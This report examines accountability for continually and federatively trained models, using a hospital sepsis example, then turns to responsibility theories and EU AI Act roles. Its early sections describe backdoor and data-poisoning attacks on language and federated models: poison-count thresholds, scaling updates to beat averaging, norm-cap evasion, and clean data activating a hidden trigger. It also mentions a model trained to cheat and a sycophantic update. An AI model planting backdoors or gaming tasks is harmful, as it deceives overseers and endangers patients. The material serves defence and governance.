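In *SilentCall*, the attack failed with fewer than 750 attack examples, even when they made up nearly half of the data. This is further evidence that the number of such examples matters more than their share of the data. But the number needed ranges from about 20 to more than 50,000, so a coordinator would have to find the threshold for its own model and for the behavior it fears most.

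The coordinator also controls factors that affect how many poisoned examples an attack needs. One is the learning rate, which sets how far each example shifts the weights. When Souly and colleagues cut it to a sixteenth of its highest setting, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. However, a lower rate also makes the model learn more slowly from good data. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data gradually removed a backdoor, in one test almost completely. This is less reassuring for a model that takes new data every month, because an attacker who is still a contributor can keep supplying poisoned examples.

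### One contributor in a federated average

A contributor to a federated model sends the coordinator a change to the weights, so it can alter that change directly as well as supply bad records. Averaging normally dilutes an attacker's update, but Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues showed in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) that the attacker can undo the dilution by multiplying the update before sending it. For example, if 100 contributors count equally and the attacker wants one weight to rise by 0.10, it sends an increase of 10. Averaging divides this by 100, so the weight rises by 0.10 as long as the honest updates roughly cancel out.

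With this method, one attacker taking part in one round achieved 100% success on the backdoor task. In a word-prediction system with 80,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that 8 attackers could reach 50% success, compared with 400 when attackers could change their data but not directly alter their updates.

The obvious defence is to cap the size of every update. Size here means the overall length of the change, calculated by squaring the change in each weight, adding up the squares and taking the square root. If an update is longer than the cap, C, the coordinator shrinks it to length C. With 100 equally weighted contributors, the most that one of them can move the average is:

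in one round: C / 100

in 50 rounds: 50 × C / 100 = C / 2

The second figure assumes that the attacker pushes in the same direction every time and that nothing opposes it. But honest contributors' training will often pull the weights back towards values that suit their data. If the trigger never appears in that data, however, their training may do little to correct how the model responds to it.

The same cap gives a hospital in a small group much more influence. Each of ten equally weighted hospitals can move the average by up to C/10 a round, or 5C over 50 rounds. If the vendor weights hospitals by their number of records, Hospital 1, with 40% of the records, can move the average by up to 0.4C a round, 40 times as much as one of 100 equally weighted contributors.

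A cap on the size of updates limits how far the weights move but not their direction, and a small movement in a well-chosen direction may be enough for a backdoor. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) describes an attacker that keeps its update small during training, so that the update still fits under the cap after the attacker multiplies it.

Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, compared capping with more selective defences. They simulated 100 contributors, with ten chosen at random to take part in each round. Four contributors were attackers, who tried to make an image classifier give a wrong label to any image with a pattern of small bars in the corner. The table gives the results after 200 rounds on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs.

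| Defence | How it treats updates | Malicious updates accepted | Attack success | Accuracy on normal images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | Averages only those most similar to the others | 5% | 9% | 84% |
| FLTrust | Favors those that agree with an update from the coordinator's own trusted data | 64% | 21% | 86% |
| FLAME | Rejects outliers, then caps the rest and adds noise | 22% | 28% | 82% |
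| Cap plus noise | Shrinks long ones and adds random noise | 100% | 71% | 87% |

The three selective defences did much better than the cap, though none stopped the attack completely. On simpler images of handwritten digits and clothes, they kept it below 3%. A tighter cap might have worked better, but Lian and colleagues chose one that lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

They also found that using four attackers instead of one raised the success rate in every comparison, with average increases ranging from 7.5 to 64.6 percentage points. This was mainly because four attackers send more malicious updates. In a related test, one attacker that attacked four times came within 6.1 percentage points of four that attacked once each. Admitting only ten carefully chosen hospitals therefore gives limited protection if one of them turns malicious, since it can send a bad update every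 month.

Multi-Krum, FLTrust and FLAME all need access to individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. A vendor that promises hospitals secure aggregation can't also promise these defences, at least in their ordinary form. It would have to rely more on testing the combined model.

The results may also be too optimistic, because real attackers need not use artificial bars. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) used natural features such as sunglasses as triggers and kept the malicious updates close to honest ones. It found that these attacks remained a practical threat, and warned against judging a defence only on artificial patches. An attack could also come from the coordinator, and no limit on the hospitals would prevent it. *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2026), a survey, points out that a dishonest or hacked coordinator can change how much each contributor counts or produce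 different versions of the model.

### Harm that comes from combining data

In the experiments described so far, the harm came from a contribution that was bad in itself, and clean data at worst failed to dilute it. But Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned data with almost no effect alone can become effective when combined with clean data.

In their main experiment, Clarke and colleagues told a language model always to answer in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. Earlier research had shown that a model can pick up another model's habits from data like this, even when the text shows no sign of them. But when they trained a fresh copy of the model on the lists, it never answered in German.

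They then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or no name. After training on both sets, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a message mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Longer training on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

The likely explanation is that in the poisoned lists, two things always appear together: the task of continuing a list of numbers and the name Michael. The model has no way to tell which of them goes with German, and training mostly links it to the task. Ordinary conversation doesn't involve that task, so the German never appears. The clean lists have the same task without the German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula:

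L = 1 / (1 + c / n_p + c / (a + q × n_c))

L is how much of the hidden habit the model shows when the trigger is present. There are n_p poisoned examples and n_c clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the habit to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76%, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones (q = 0) leaves it at 3%. Clarke and colleagues treat the formula as a simplified hypothesis, but their experiment was consistent with its prediction that unrelated clean examples don't strengthen the habit, since replacing the clean lists with general instructions reduced the German answers to zero.

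The effect also appeared in a small classifier of handwritten digits. The researchers put a white patch on some images of the digits 0 to 4, labeled them all as 7, and tested whether the patch would make the classifier call other digits 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labeled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data raised the rate at which this happened from 9.8% to 60.5%.

In another test, the poisoned data consisted of examples of a model cheating on tasks under an instruction that encouraged cheating. Before training, the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers 4.3% of the time under that instruction. The rate rose to 6.7% after training on the poisoned examples alone, and to 15.7% when clean examples made up most of the training data.

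This seems to conflict with Souly and colleagues' finding that the amount of clean data made little difference. The results may differ because Souly and colleagues' poisoned examples showed the exact behavior they later tested for, whereas Clarke and colleagues tested whether a behavior would spread beyond the poisoned examples. On the digits 0 to 4 themselves, the patch almost always worked, with or without the clean images.

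The language models in these experiments were small and the researchers designed the poison themselves, so it is uncertain how often this would happen by accident. But a group of hospitals would provide the right conditions. Their records share a format and a task, and each hospital's records may have a distinguishing feature, such as a local code. Suppose Hospital 4's records contain a hidden fault and its local code. The vendor trains a test model on those records alone and finds nothing wrong. Once the vendor adds the other nine hospitals' records, the shared model might learn to behave differently whenever a record contains Hospital 4's code.

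The nine hospitals would have done nothing wrong, although the fault would not have appeared without their data. They could not have prevented it by checking their own records more carefully. The vendor combines the contributions, so it needs to test the resulting model, including on inputs that carry each hospital's local marks. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such marks before mixing data from different sources, but they haven't tested whether this works.

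### Retraining on outcomes that the model has changed

Feedback loops can make a model worse even when every contributor is honest and every record is accurate. Vaid and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, simulated this with a model that predicted which patients would die, using data from 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. They assumed that clinicians acted on some of the model's warnings and saved some of the patients. They then changed the recorded outcomes to match and retrained the model on the changed data.

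Each version of the model was adjusted to catch 90% of deaths. After a single retraining, the model's specificity, the proportion of surviving patients for whom it correctly gave no warning, fell by between 9% and 39%, depending on how often clinicians followed the warnings and how well the treatment worked. The retrained model would therefore raise more false alarms.

The sepsis model's feedback loop could even switch its warnings off. Imagine 1,000 patients with the same alarming signs, of whom 300 would develop sepsis without early treatment. The model warns about all of them. Doctors treat 80% early, and the treatment prevents half of the cases it reaches:

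recorded cases = 300 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 180

The next version learns that these signs carry a risk of 18% instead of 30%. If the model warns only above 20%, it no longer flags these patients, doctors stop giving them early treatment, and 300 of them develop sepsis. A later version trained on those outcomes would start warning again. The records become more misleading for training when doctors respond better to the warnings.

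Vaid and colleagues found that one model can also damage another. A model that predicts deaths lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when they trained it on data collected after a kidney injury model came into use. If different vendors supplied the two models, the vendor of the death prediction model might never learn why its data had changed.

These are simulations of intensive care, and the size of the effect depends on assumptions about doctors and treatments that are hard to check in advance. Still, the cause is clear enough to suggest that a vendor should ask each hospital to record when the model gave a warning and what the staff did about it, since the outcome alone cannot show whether a patient was never in danger or recovered because of the warning.

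## Grounds for holding a party responsible

Patients are owed an explanation even when nobody is at fault, as in a feedback loop, but the reasons for choosing who should give it conflict. Two well-known arguments suggest there may be no good choice.

### Many hands

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability, partly because of "many hands". So many people contribute to a system that whoever triggers an accident is often not the person who made the decision behind it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies this to machine learning. Bias may enter when one team chooses the data and grow when another selects the final model, so neither team caused the whole problem.

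The paper also revisits Nissenbaum's complaint that developers excuse "bugs" as unavoidable. Suppose the sepsis vendor's tests show that its model catches 94% of cases. When the model misses a patient at Hospital 3, the vendor can say that the patient was among the expected 6%. To check that claim, someone would have to run the previous version on the same patient's record and see whether it gave a warning.

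The problem gets harder when the contributors belong to different organisations. A company can order its own staff to explain what they did, but *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) points out that typically nobody controls a whole supply chain. Each party can see who else is involved only as far as its "accountability horizon", which may be just a step or two away. Hospital 3 deals with the vendor and can't see Hospital 7's records. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) still found relatively little documentation of which organisations depend on which.

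The ten-hospital example is simpler than many of these chains because a single vendor combines all the hospitals' updates and releases the result. The vendor may struggle to find out which hospital sent a bad update, but that is a poor excuse for not testing what it released.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does. People are responsible only for what they control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose what to do. With an ordinary machine, the operator can learn from the manual how it will behave. If the machine works as described, the operator is responsible for the results, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer is. But no manual can fully describe a machine that changes its behavior during use.

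Matthias gives the example of an elevator system that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings after installation. Such systems learn by trial and error, so they make some errors even when their designers have done everything right. Matthias thought that society would not give these machines up and would have to find a way to deal with harm for which nobody was responsible.

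The sepsis vendor has a weaker excuse than the elevator manufacturer, because each monthly version of its model stays fixed while the hospitals use it, and the vendor can test that version first. Matthias's argument applies much better to a model that updates continuously without checkpoints, although somebody chose to run it that way. Some of the control that the vendor gives up passes to the hospitals, which can be held responsible for how they keep their records.

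Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, makes a more general reply. People decide what a learning system's training rewards, which data it uses and where to deploy it. Hilbert compares the developer to a manufacturer of dice, who doesn't choose any particular roll but does choose the number of sides and how to balance them. Suppose one in 200 of the vendor's monthly versions passes its tests with a dangerous fault. The chance of releasing at least one such version in five years is:

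1 − (199/200)^60 ≈ 26%

The vendor can't know which month will go wrong, but it can decide whether a 26% risk is acceptable and pay for better tests if it isn't. Matthias dismissed statistics of this kind because they don't rule out any individual error. That may excuse the vendor for failing to predict a particular error, but not for accepting the risk. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without properly warning of the dangers.

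*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on US negligence law, rejects the similar excuse that developers could not have foreseen a harm because the exact chain of events was new or obscure. It argues that accepting this excuse would put responsibility in the wrong place. The vendor can foresee that some hospital will eventually change its coding, even if it can't be expected to foresee that Hospital 7 will recode its blood results in March.

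A different reply is to assign responsibility in advance. Cooper and colleagues note that an accountable party need not have caused the harm. Others may choose it because it has the money, holds a senior position or can explain what happened. The contract could require the vendor to explain every harmful version of the model, so a patient's family would not have to wait for engineers to trace the fault. This would be less unfair than Matthias feared if the vendor knowingly accepted the duty and could charge for it.

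Assigning responsibility in advance can also be abused. Cobbe and colleagues describe AI providers that offer take-it-or-leave-it contracts and disclaim responsibility for what happens when customers use their services. A small hospital might sign such a contract without being able to inspect the model. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that naming a customer as the system's owner does not by itself make that customer responsible for parts it can't control.

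### Control, knowledge, benefit and cost

Control is the most familiar reason for holding someone responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* says it makes no sense to blame people for an accident they could not have influenced. *Law at the Speed of AI* treats an AI system as a stack of layers and suggests that whoever controls a layer should be liable when it fails. When a vendor combines model updates from several hospitals, the vendor controls the averaging rule, the tests and the release. Each hospital controls its own records, whether it sends an update and what its staff do when the model gives a warning.

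But a party may control something without knowing that it is going wrong. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) observe in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that developers know their models' limitations but not how customers will use them, while users know their own purposes but may not know the models' limitations. Companies may keep what they know confidential, or fail to notice a risk they have created. Some risks appear only when several parties' work is combined, as in Clarke and colleagues' experiments, where clean data made poisoned data effective.

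Hilbert grades responsibility by what a party knew or should have known, because counting only actual knowledge would let a vendor reduce its responsibility by testing less. Researchers have published simulations of feedback loops in hospital models, so a vendor can hardly excuse itself by saying it never considered such loops.

Benefiting from the model is another possible ground for responsibility. Cobbe and colleagues note that some AI providers refine their models using customers' data, which moves part of the development cost into a service that customers pay for. They object to rules that would place legal duties on customers who can't fulfil them while shielding the providers that profit. In the invented example, the vendor could sell an eleventh hospital a model improved with data from the first ten hospitals' patients.

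The hospitals benefit too, probably not in proportion to the data they supply. Hospital 1 holds 40% of the records and might train a decent model alone, so a small hospital may gain more from sharing. But it would be strange to blame the small hospital more for Hospital 7's mistake because it benefits more. Benefit seems a better reason for asking a party to help pay for harm than for blaming it.

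The fourth ground is the cost of prevention. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. This often means placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose Hospital 7 can report a coding change for $200, while the vendor would have to spend $10,000 on testing to discover it. If Hospital 7 doesn't report the change, it should bear the cost of any resulting accident. But if a software fault corrupts the records and nobody notices, all ten hospitals would need regular audits to catch it, which would cost $30,000 at $3,000 each. The vendor's $10,000 test is then cheaper if it works equally well.

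The table applies the grounds of knowledge and cost to four failures. In all four, the vendor controls the release and the same parties benefit from the shared model, so control and benefit don't distinguish the cases.

| What happened | Who knew of the risk | Who could have prevented the harm most cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital 7 changed its coding and told nobody | Hospital 7, if it realised that coding affects the model | Hospital 7, by reporting the change |
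| Hospital 7 reported the change, but the vendor released the new version anyway | Both | The vendor, by delaying the release |
| A software fault corrupted Hospital 7's records unnoticed | Nobody | The vendor, by testing the combined model |
| Successful early treatment taught the model to ignore warning signs | The vendor should have known | The vendor, if hospitals record how staff respond to warnings |

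The grounds mostly support holding the vendor responsible in the last three cases. In the first case they support different answers, and the difference is sharper if Hospital 7 discovers that its records are faulty after it has sent its update. Hospital 7 then knows about the fault, but only the vendor can block the release. Reed and colleagues cite an argument by the legal scholars Fraser and Suzor that a responsible party needs knowledge and control at the same time. By that standard, neither party is responsible until Hospital 7 contacts the vendor.

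It is reasonable to hold Hospital 7 responsible for reporting the fault promptly, and the vendor for having someone ready to receive the report and stop the release. If the hospitals use secure aggregation, the vendor can't just subtract Hospital 7's update from the total. It may have to repeat the round without that hospital or keep the old version for another month. If the vendor releases the new version anyway, it takes on most of the responsibility. A prompt report should also count in Hospital 7's favor, since otherwise the hospital might be safer staying silent.

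Developers also need to keep deployers informed. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, calls for developers to tell deployers about a system's intended uses and for deployers to report its actual effects. Hospital 7 may not realise that a coding change matters unless the vendor has told it which fields the model uses.

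### Sole, proportional or joint responsibility

The simplest arrangement is to make the coordinator solely responsible. An injured patient then has one party to pursue, and that party has a strong reason to test each version. OpenAI and Cursor took responsibility in this way for changes learned from their users' behavior.

The main objection to making the vendor pay for all the harm is that contributors may grow careless. Suppose a monthly check of its records costs a hospital $3,000 and prevents an average of $20,000 of harm across the group. The check is worthwhile, but the hospital saves no money by doing it. This is a prediction from incentives, and a hospital may stay careful anyway out of concern for its own patients. The vendor can also make checks a condition of taking part, though that works better with ten hospitals than with millions of anonymous users, who have little reason to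 check anything and can't reasonably be expected to.

Making developers solely responsible might also deter them. *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (Bagave, Westberg and colleagues, 2025) cites a warning that making AI developers legally accountable for AI decisions could cause conflict between institutions and turn them against using AI.

Another arrangement divides responsibility in proportion to contribution. Hilbert proposes that each party's share depend on how far its intentions shaped the harmful output, but these shares may be impossible to measure. Records are easy to count, but their number is often a misleading measure of contribution. By that measure, Hospital 1 would take 40% of the hospitals' responsibility for an error that came entirely from Hospital 7. A contributor with very few records can also do great damage, as Souly and colleagues' backdoors showed.

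Asking whether the harm would have happened without each party's contribution doesn't always help either. If a hidden fault in Hospital 4's data becomes active only when the vendor adds the other nine hospitals' clean records, removing either Hospital 4's data or the other nine's would have prevented the harm, so each side appears fully responsible. It would be fairer to ask who failed to do their job, since the nine hospitals did nothing wrong.

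Hilbert accepts that shares are hard to prove and points out that the law has usually divided them by a rule instead of calculating exact probabilities. One model is US law on cleaning up polluted sites, where, in Hilbert's account, each contributor is liable for its share unless it proves otherwise. The same rule would give the hospitals a reason to keep good records. But secure aggregation would make innocence harder to prove. A hospital would need to have saved its updates and evidence that they were the ones it sent.

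Bagave and colleagues recommend joint responsibility, where the parties answer together, for treatment decisions that doctors make with AI. Doctors are usually held responsible for the final decision, even though they can't fully understand the model and other people's work has influenced what they decide. Under the proposed framework, each party remains responsible for its own product and process, while the AI team and the healthcare professionals are jointly accountable for the decision. In the sepsis example, Hospital 7 would answer for its data, the vendor would answer for the model, and the vendor and Hospital 3's clinicians would answer together for the patient's treatment.

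Bagave and colleagues expect this to encourage communication and reduce scapegoating, but they haven't tested the framework in practice. It could have the opposite effect if each party assumes that another is doing the checking. Cobbe and colleagues also point out that European data protection law requires joint controllers of personal data to agree how to divide their duties, which parties can't do if they don't know of each other. The users whose edits train a coding assistant could not reach such an agreement, although ten hospitals could.

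Extending joint responsibility to all ten hospitals might also discourage them from joining. Suppose each hospital has a 1% chance per year of sending a seriously harmful update, independently of the others. A hospital that answers only for itself faces a 1% risk. If it must answer for the whole group, the risk is:

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%

A careful hospital has the most to lose from this arrangement, because it takes on other hospitals' risks and adds little risk of its own. If careful hospitals stay out, the remaining group will be more dangerous and the model will learn from worse data.

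These objections support combining the grounds. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, would keep the regulated organisation that uses the AI primarily responsible, while taking into account what its suppliers contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. This suits a bank that chooses how to use a model and already answers to a regulator. It suits Hospital 3 less well when the fault began in another hospital's records, which Hospital 3 had no right to inspect. In that case, the vendor is better placed to answer first for the faulty version, and Hospital 7 should answer to the vendor for failing to report its coding change. Hospital 3 would still have to explain how its staff used the score, including whether they relied on a low score when the patient was visibly getting worse.

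## Working out who holds which duty under regulation

Regulators define roles in advance and attach duties to them, rather than weighing control, knowledge, benefit and cost again after every accident. A vendor or hospital therefore first has to find out which role it holds. Under the EU AI Act, the most important roles are provider and deployer. The Act has no role for a contributor as such, so Hospital 7's duties depend on what else it does with the model.

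The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the EU AI Act on 8 July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems and expanded Article 25, which determines who counts as the provider when several organisations have worked on a system. Summaries from before July give earlier dates and omit some of the duties.

### A procedure for assigning roles

Roles attach to a particular system, so it helps to take one version of one model and ask these questions in order.

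1. Is the system high-risk? If not, most of the duties of providers and deployers fall away, though the rules on general-purpose models and personal data may still apply.
2. Who develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under their own name? That party is the provider.
3. Who uses it under their own authority? Those parties are deployers.
4. Has anyone else put their name on it, substantially modified it or given it a new high-risk purpose? That party may have become the provider.
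5. Who supplies models, tools or components that the provider builds into the system? The provider needs a written agreement with them.
6. Does the system contain a general-purpose model that another company has retrained? If the retraining was heavy enough, that company is the provider of the modified model.
7. Who decides why and how to use the personal data? Those parties are controllers under data protection law.

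One party can hold several roles. Roles can also change, so the parties should reassess them whenever somebody alters the model in an unplanned way or uses it for something new.

### Which systems are high-risk, and from when

Schnurr (2026) wrote *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* for the think tank CERRE, with support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft. The paper describes two ways for a system to be high-risk. The first is to be a product covered by the safety laws in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of one, if an outside body must assess that product. The second is to have a purpose listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. The sepsis model would probably be high-risk as a medical device under Annex I, while a tool that ranks job applicants falls under Annex III.

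According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, the duties of deployers start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The law firm William Fry calculates in *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) that these dates are sixteen and twelve months later than the original ones. The European Parliament and Council blamed the postponement on late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. As of December 2026, nobody owes the high-risk duties yet, but a hospital that signs a five-year contract now will still be using the model when they begin.

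The provider is the first to decide whether a system is high-risk. It can conclude that an Annex III system poses no significant risk, for example because the system only prepares material for a human assessment. It must document its reasons, and an authority can overrule it. Until that happens, customers may believe they have no duties as deployers either, so they should ask to see the assessment. For Annex I products, the Commission can limit some of the Act's requirements where the product's own safety law already gives equal protection. The sepsis vendor's duties could therefore shrink before 2028.

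Most of the recorded failures, such as those of Tay and Composer, happened in systems that would probably not be classed as high-risk, so the duties of high-risk providers and deployers would have done little for the people affected.

### What the provider and the deployer must do

Article 72 of the Act makes the provider responsible for monitoring after release. The vendor must plan how to collect and analyse performance data throughout the model's life, including data from the hospitals. It must use these data to check that the model still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, it must also examine how the model interacts with other AI systems.

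The hospitals must monitor the model too. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system on the basis of the provider's instructions and to send the provider relevant information. If Hospital 3 has reason to think the model may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must promptly tell the vendor or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products. It must also stop using the model, even if the vendor disagrees.

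This arrangement relies heavily on good instructions. If the vendor asks hospitals to report only crashes and missing scores, a hospital could follow the instructions and still not notice that sepsis warnings have become rarer. Banks can also meet the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules for financial institutions.

After a serious incident, such as a death, the deployer must immediately inform the provider, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. Article 73 requires the provider to report the incident to the authorities. As adopted in 2024, it normally requires the report within 15 days of the provider learning of the incident, or 10 days for a death. If the deployer can't reach the provider, the deployer must follow these reporting rules instead.

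Medical devices are partly exempt from Article 73, because their manufacturers already report deaths and injuries under the EU's medical device law. The sepsis vendor would use that law to report a death that followed a missed warning. It would report under Article 73 if a new version broke a law that protects fundamental rights, for instance by discriminating against an ethnic group.

Article 73 also bars a provider that is investigating an incident from altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause, unless it tells the authorities first. A company that updates its model every five hours would have to save the faulty checkpoint almost immediately.

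Deployers must keep a high-risk system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, as far as those logs are under their control. That is a short time for a model that changes every month. If a fault enters the sepsis model in January and doctors discover it in September, a hospital that kept only the minimum has logs from March onwards. The hospital can't see how the model behaved before the fault or when the fault first appeared. The Act requires a longer period if the system's purpose calls for one, which seems to be the case for a model that learns from several hospitals.

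Article 26 also requires each hospital to make sure that its input data are relevant and representative, as far as it controls them. Input data are what the model uses to produce a score, such as a patient's vital signs. Training data come under a separate data governance requirement, which the provider must meet. So when Hospital 7 changes its coding, Article 26 covers the scores its own patients receive, but it doesn't clearly cover the update Hospital 7 sends to everyone else. The vendor is responsible for the quality of the training data, even though federated learning prevents it from seeing them.

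### When someone else becomes the provider

*Article 25*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, contains the current rules and lists three ways for another party to become the provider of a high-risk system. It can put its own name or trademark on the system, although a contract may allocate the duties differently. It can make a substantial modification to a high-risk system that remains high-risk. Or it can change the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

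A conformity assessment checks that a system meets the high-risk requirements before release. A later change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes that result from learning do not count as substantial modifications if the provider planned and assessed them in advance.

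Suppose the vendor's assessment covers adults on general wards, but Hospital 3 retrains its copy on children's records and uses it to treat children. Hospital 3 would probably become the provider of that copy, because it has changed the purpose that the vendor assessed. The vendor then "shall no longer be considered to be a provider of that specific AI system", but it is still the provider of the version that the other nine hospitals use. If the vendor had made the change itself, it would have remained the provider and needed a new conformity assessment.

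Many changes are harder to classify. Schnurr imagines a retailer that buys a tool for ranking job applicants. If the retailer extends the tool to internal promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, it has probably made a substantial modification. Schnurr leaves open whether the same is true if the retailer only retrains the tool on the past year's applications, which could change how accurately the tool judges different groups of people. It is also an open question if the retailer adjusts the scoring weights through the vendor's settings, which could change the risks without any new code or training. A deployer could therefore become a provider without realising it, and take on duties that it lacks the staff or documents to fulfil.

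The first provider has to help. The Act already required it to cooperate, and the July amendment lists what this includes where relevant:

| What the first provider must supply | Example for Hospital 3 |
|---|---|
| "technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance" | The vendor's test results and a description of the training |
| Information about "known limitations and failure modes" | A warning that the model misses sepsis in patients on certain drugs |
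| "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation" | A test system on which Hospital 3 can compare its copy with the original |

The list gives Hospital 3 something specific to ask for, but the first provider can still protect trade secrets. It also has to disclose only the failure modes it knows about, so a vendor that tests less has less to disclose. The first provider owes no such help if it clearly stated that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one. The sepsis vendor probably couldn't use this exception, because its system is already high-risk.

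More basically, the vendor may not know that Hospital 3 has changed anything. Schnurr finds no direct duty on the modifying party to notify the original provider, and it is unclear how closely providers must watch for modifications. The contract should therefore require Hospital 3 to notify the vendor before using a retrained copy on patients.

Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a part of it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The July amendment added AI models to the list of things a supplier might provide. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models. If a company built a recruitment tool on Kimi K2.5, for example, it would apparently need an agreement with Moonshot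 AI, even though anyone can download the weights. Moonshot seems unlikely to negotiate with everyone who downloads them. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary template contract terms, which could make these agreements easier.

A combined system can become less safe even when nobody has substantially modified any part of it. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses AI systems from four vendors. One system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses this estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward afterwards. The first vendor releases a planned update that makes its estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system may then perform worse, because it was set up for the old estimates. Article 25 gives nobody a new role here. Both vendors still have to monitor their systems, but the hospital may be the only party that can see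 the whole chain.

Testing on real patients raises a similar difficulty. Suppose the sepsis vendor tries a new version at Hospital 2 while the other hospitals keep the old one. The Act exempts testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. A separate route allows real-world tests of high-risk systems, under conditions that include a test plan, registration and informed consent. The July amendment opened this route to Annex I products, which include medical devices. If the vendor doesn't use it, an authority might treat the trial as a release of the new version, with all the duties that follow.

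The Commission has promised guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain and on substantial modification. Schnurr described them as forthcoming in June 2026, and they do not seem to have appeared by early December. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 instead cover which systems are high-risk. For now, a hospital and a vendor have little official guidance if they disagree about who has become the provider.

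### A hospital that only sends updates

A research hospital might train the sepsis model on its own records every month and send the vendor the resulting updates, but never use the scores to treat anyone. The hospital is not the provider, because the vendor supplies the model under the vendor's name, and it is not a deployer, because it doesn't use the model for its intended purpose.

It would be hard to argue that any one contributor is a third party that modifies the system, because the vendor combines the updates and releases the result. Similarly, for general-purpose models, the Commission usually regards the coordinator of a consortium as the provider.

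The hospital most closely fits the role of a supplier that needs a written agreement. Article 25 lists AI systems, models, tools, services, components and processes, but it doesn't mention training data or updates. A locally trained model sounds like an "AI model", while a change in the weights might count as a component. It would be odd for the hospital's duties to depend on which of the two it sends, since the average is the same either way. In both cases, the vendor should have a written agreement that includes a duty to report coding changes.

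| Party | Likely role for a high-risk system |
|---|---|
| Vendor that issues the monthly version | Provider |
| Hospital that uses the model and sends updates | Deployer, and possibly supplier |
| Research hospital that only sends updates | Possibly supplier, otherwise none |
| Hospital that puts its own name on the model | Provider, unless a contract allocates the duties differently |
| Hospital that treats patients with its own retrained copy | Deployer, and also provider if the modification is substantial |
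| Patient whose records train the model | None |

The research hospital could damage the shared model as much as any other contributor, but it might have no duties under the Act. The vendor therefore has to impose duties on the hospital by contract.

### General-purpose models and the one-third line

Separate rules already apply to general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page, the rules apply from 2 August 2025, and the Commission enforces them from 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Providers must, among other things, document the model, inform companies that build on it and publish a summary of its training content.

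A provider that updates its own model remains the provider, and the Commission treats the result as the same model, so OpenAI's sycophantic update would not have created a new one. Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the large-scale risks of the most capable models). The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

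Suppose a company takes a model that another company trained with 3 × 10^24 operations, and updates it every five hours using 10^20 operations each time:

line = 3 × 10^24 / 3 = 10^24 operations

updates in a year = 8,760 hours / 5 hours = 1,752

computation in a year = 1,752 × 10^20 ≈ 1.75 × 10^23 operations

Each update uses a ten-thousandth of the amount that would make the company a provider. A year's updates together use about 17.5% of it, so the running total would reach that amount after about 5.7 years. If each update were ten times as large, this would take seven months.

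The guidelines don't specify whether companies should add their updates together. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out this omission and advises companies to keep a running total, partly because the guidelines treat a model as having a continuing lifecycle. This seems sensible, because a company could otherwise stay under the threshold by splitting one large modification into many small ones.

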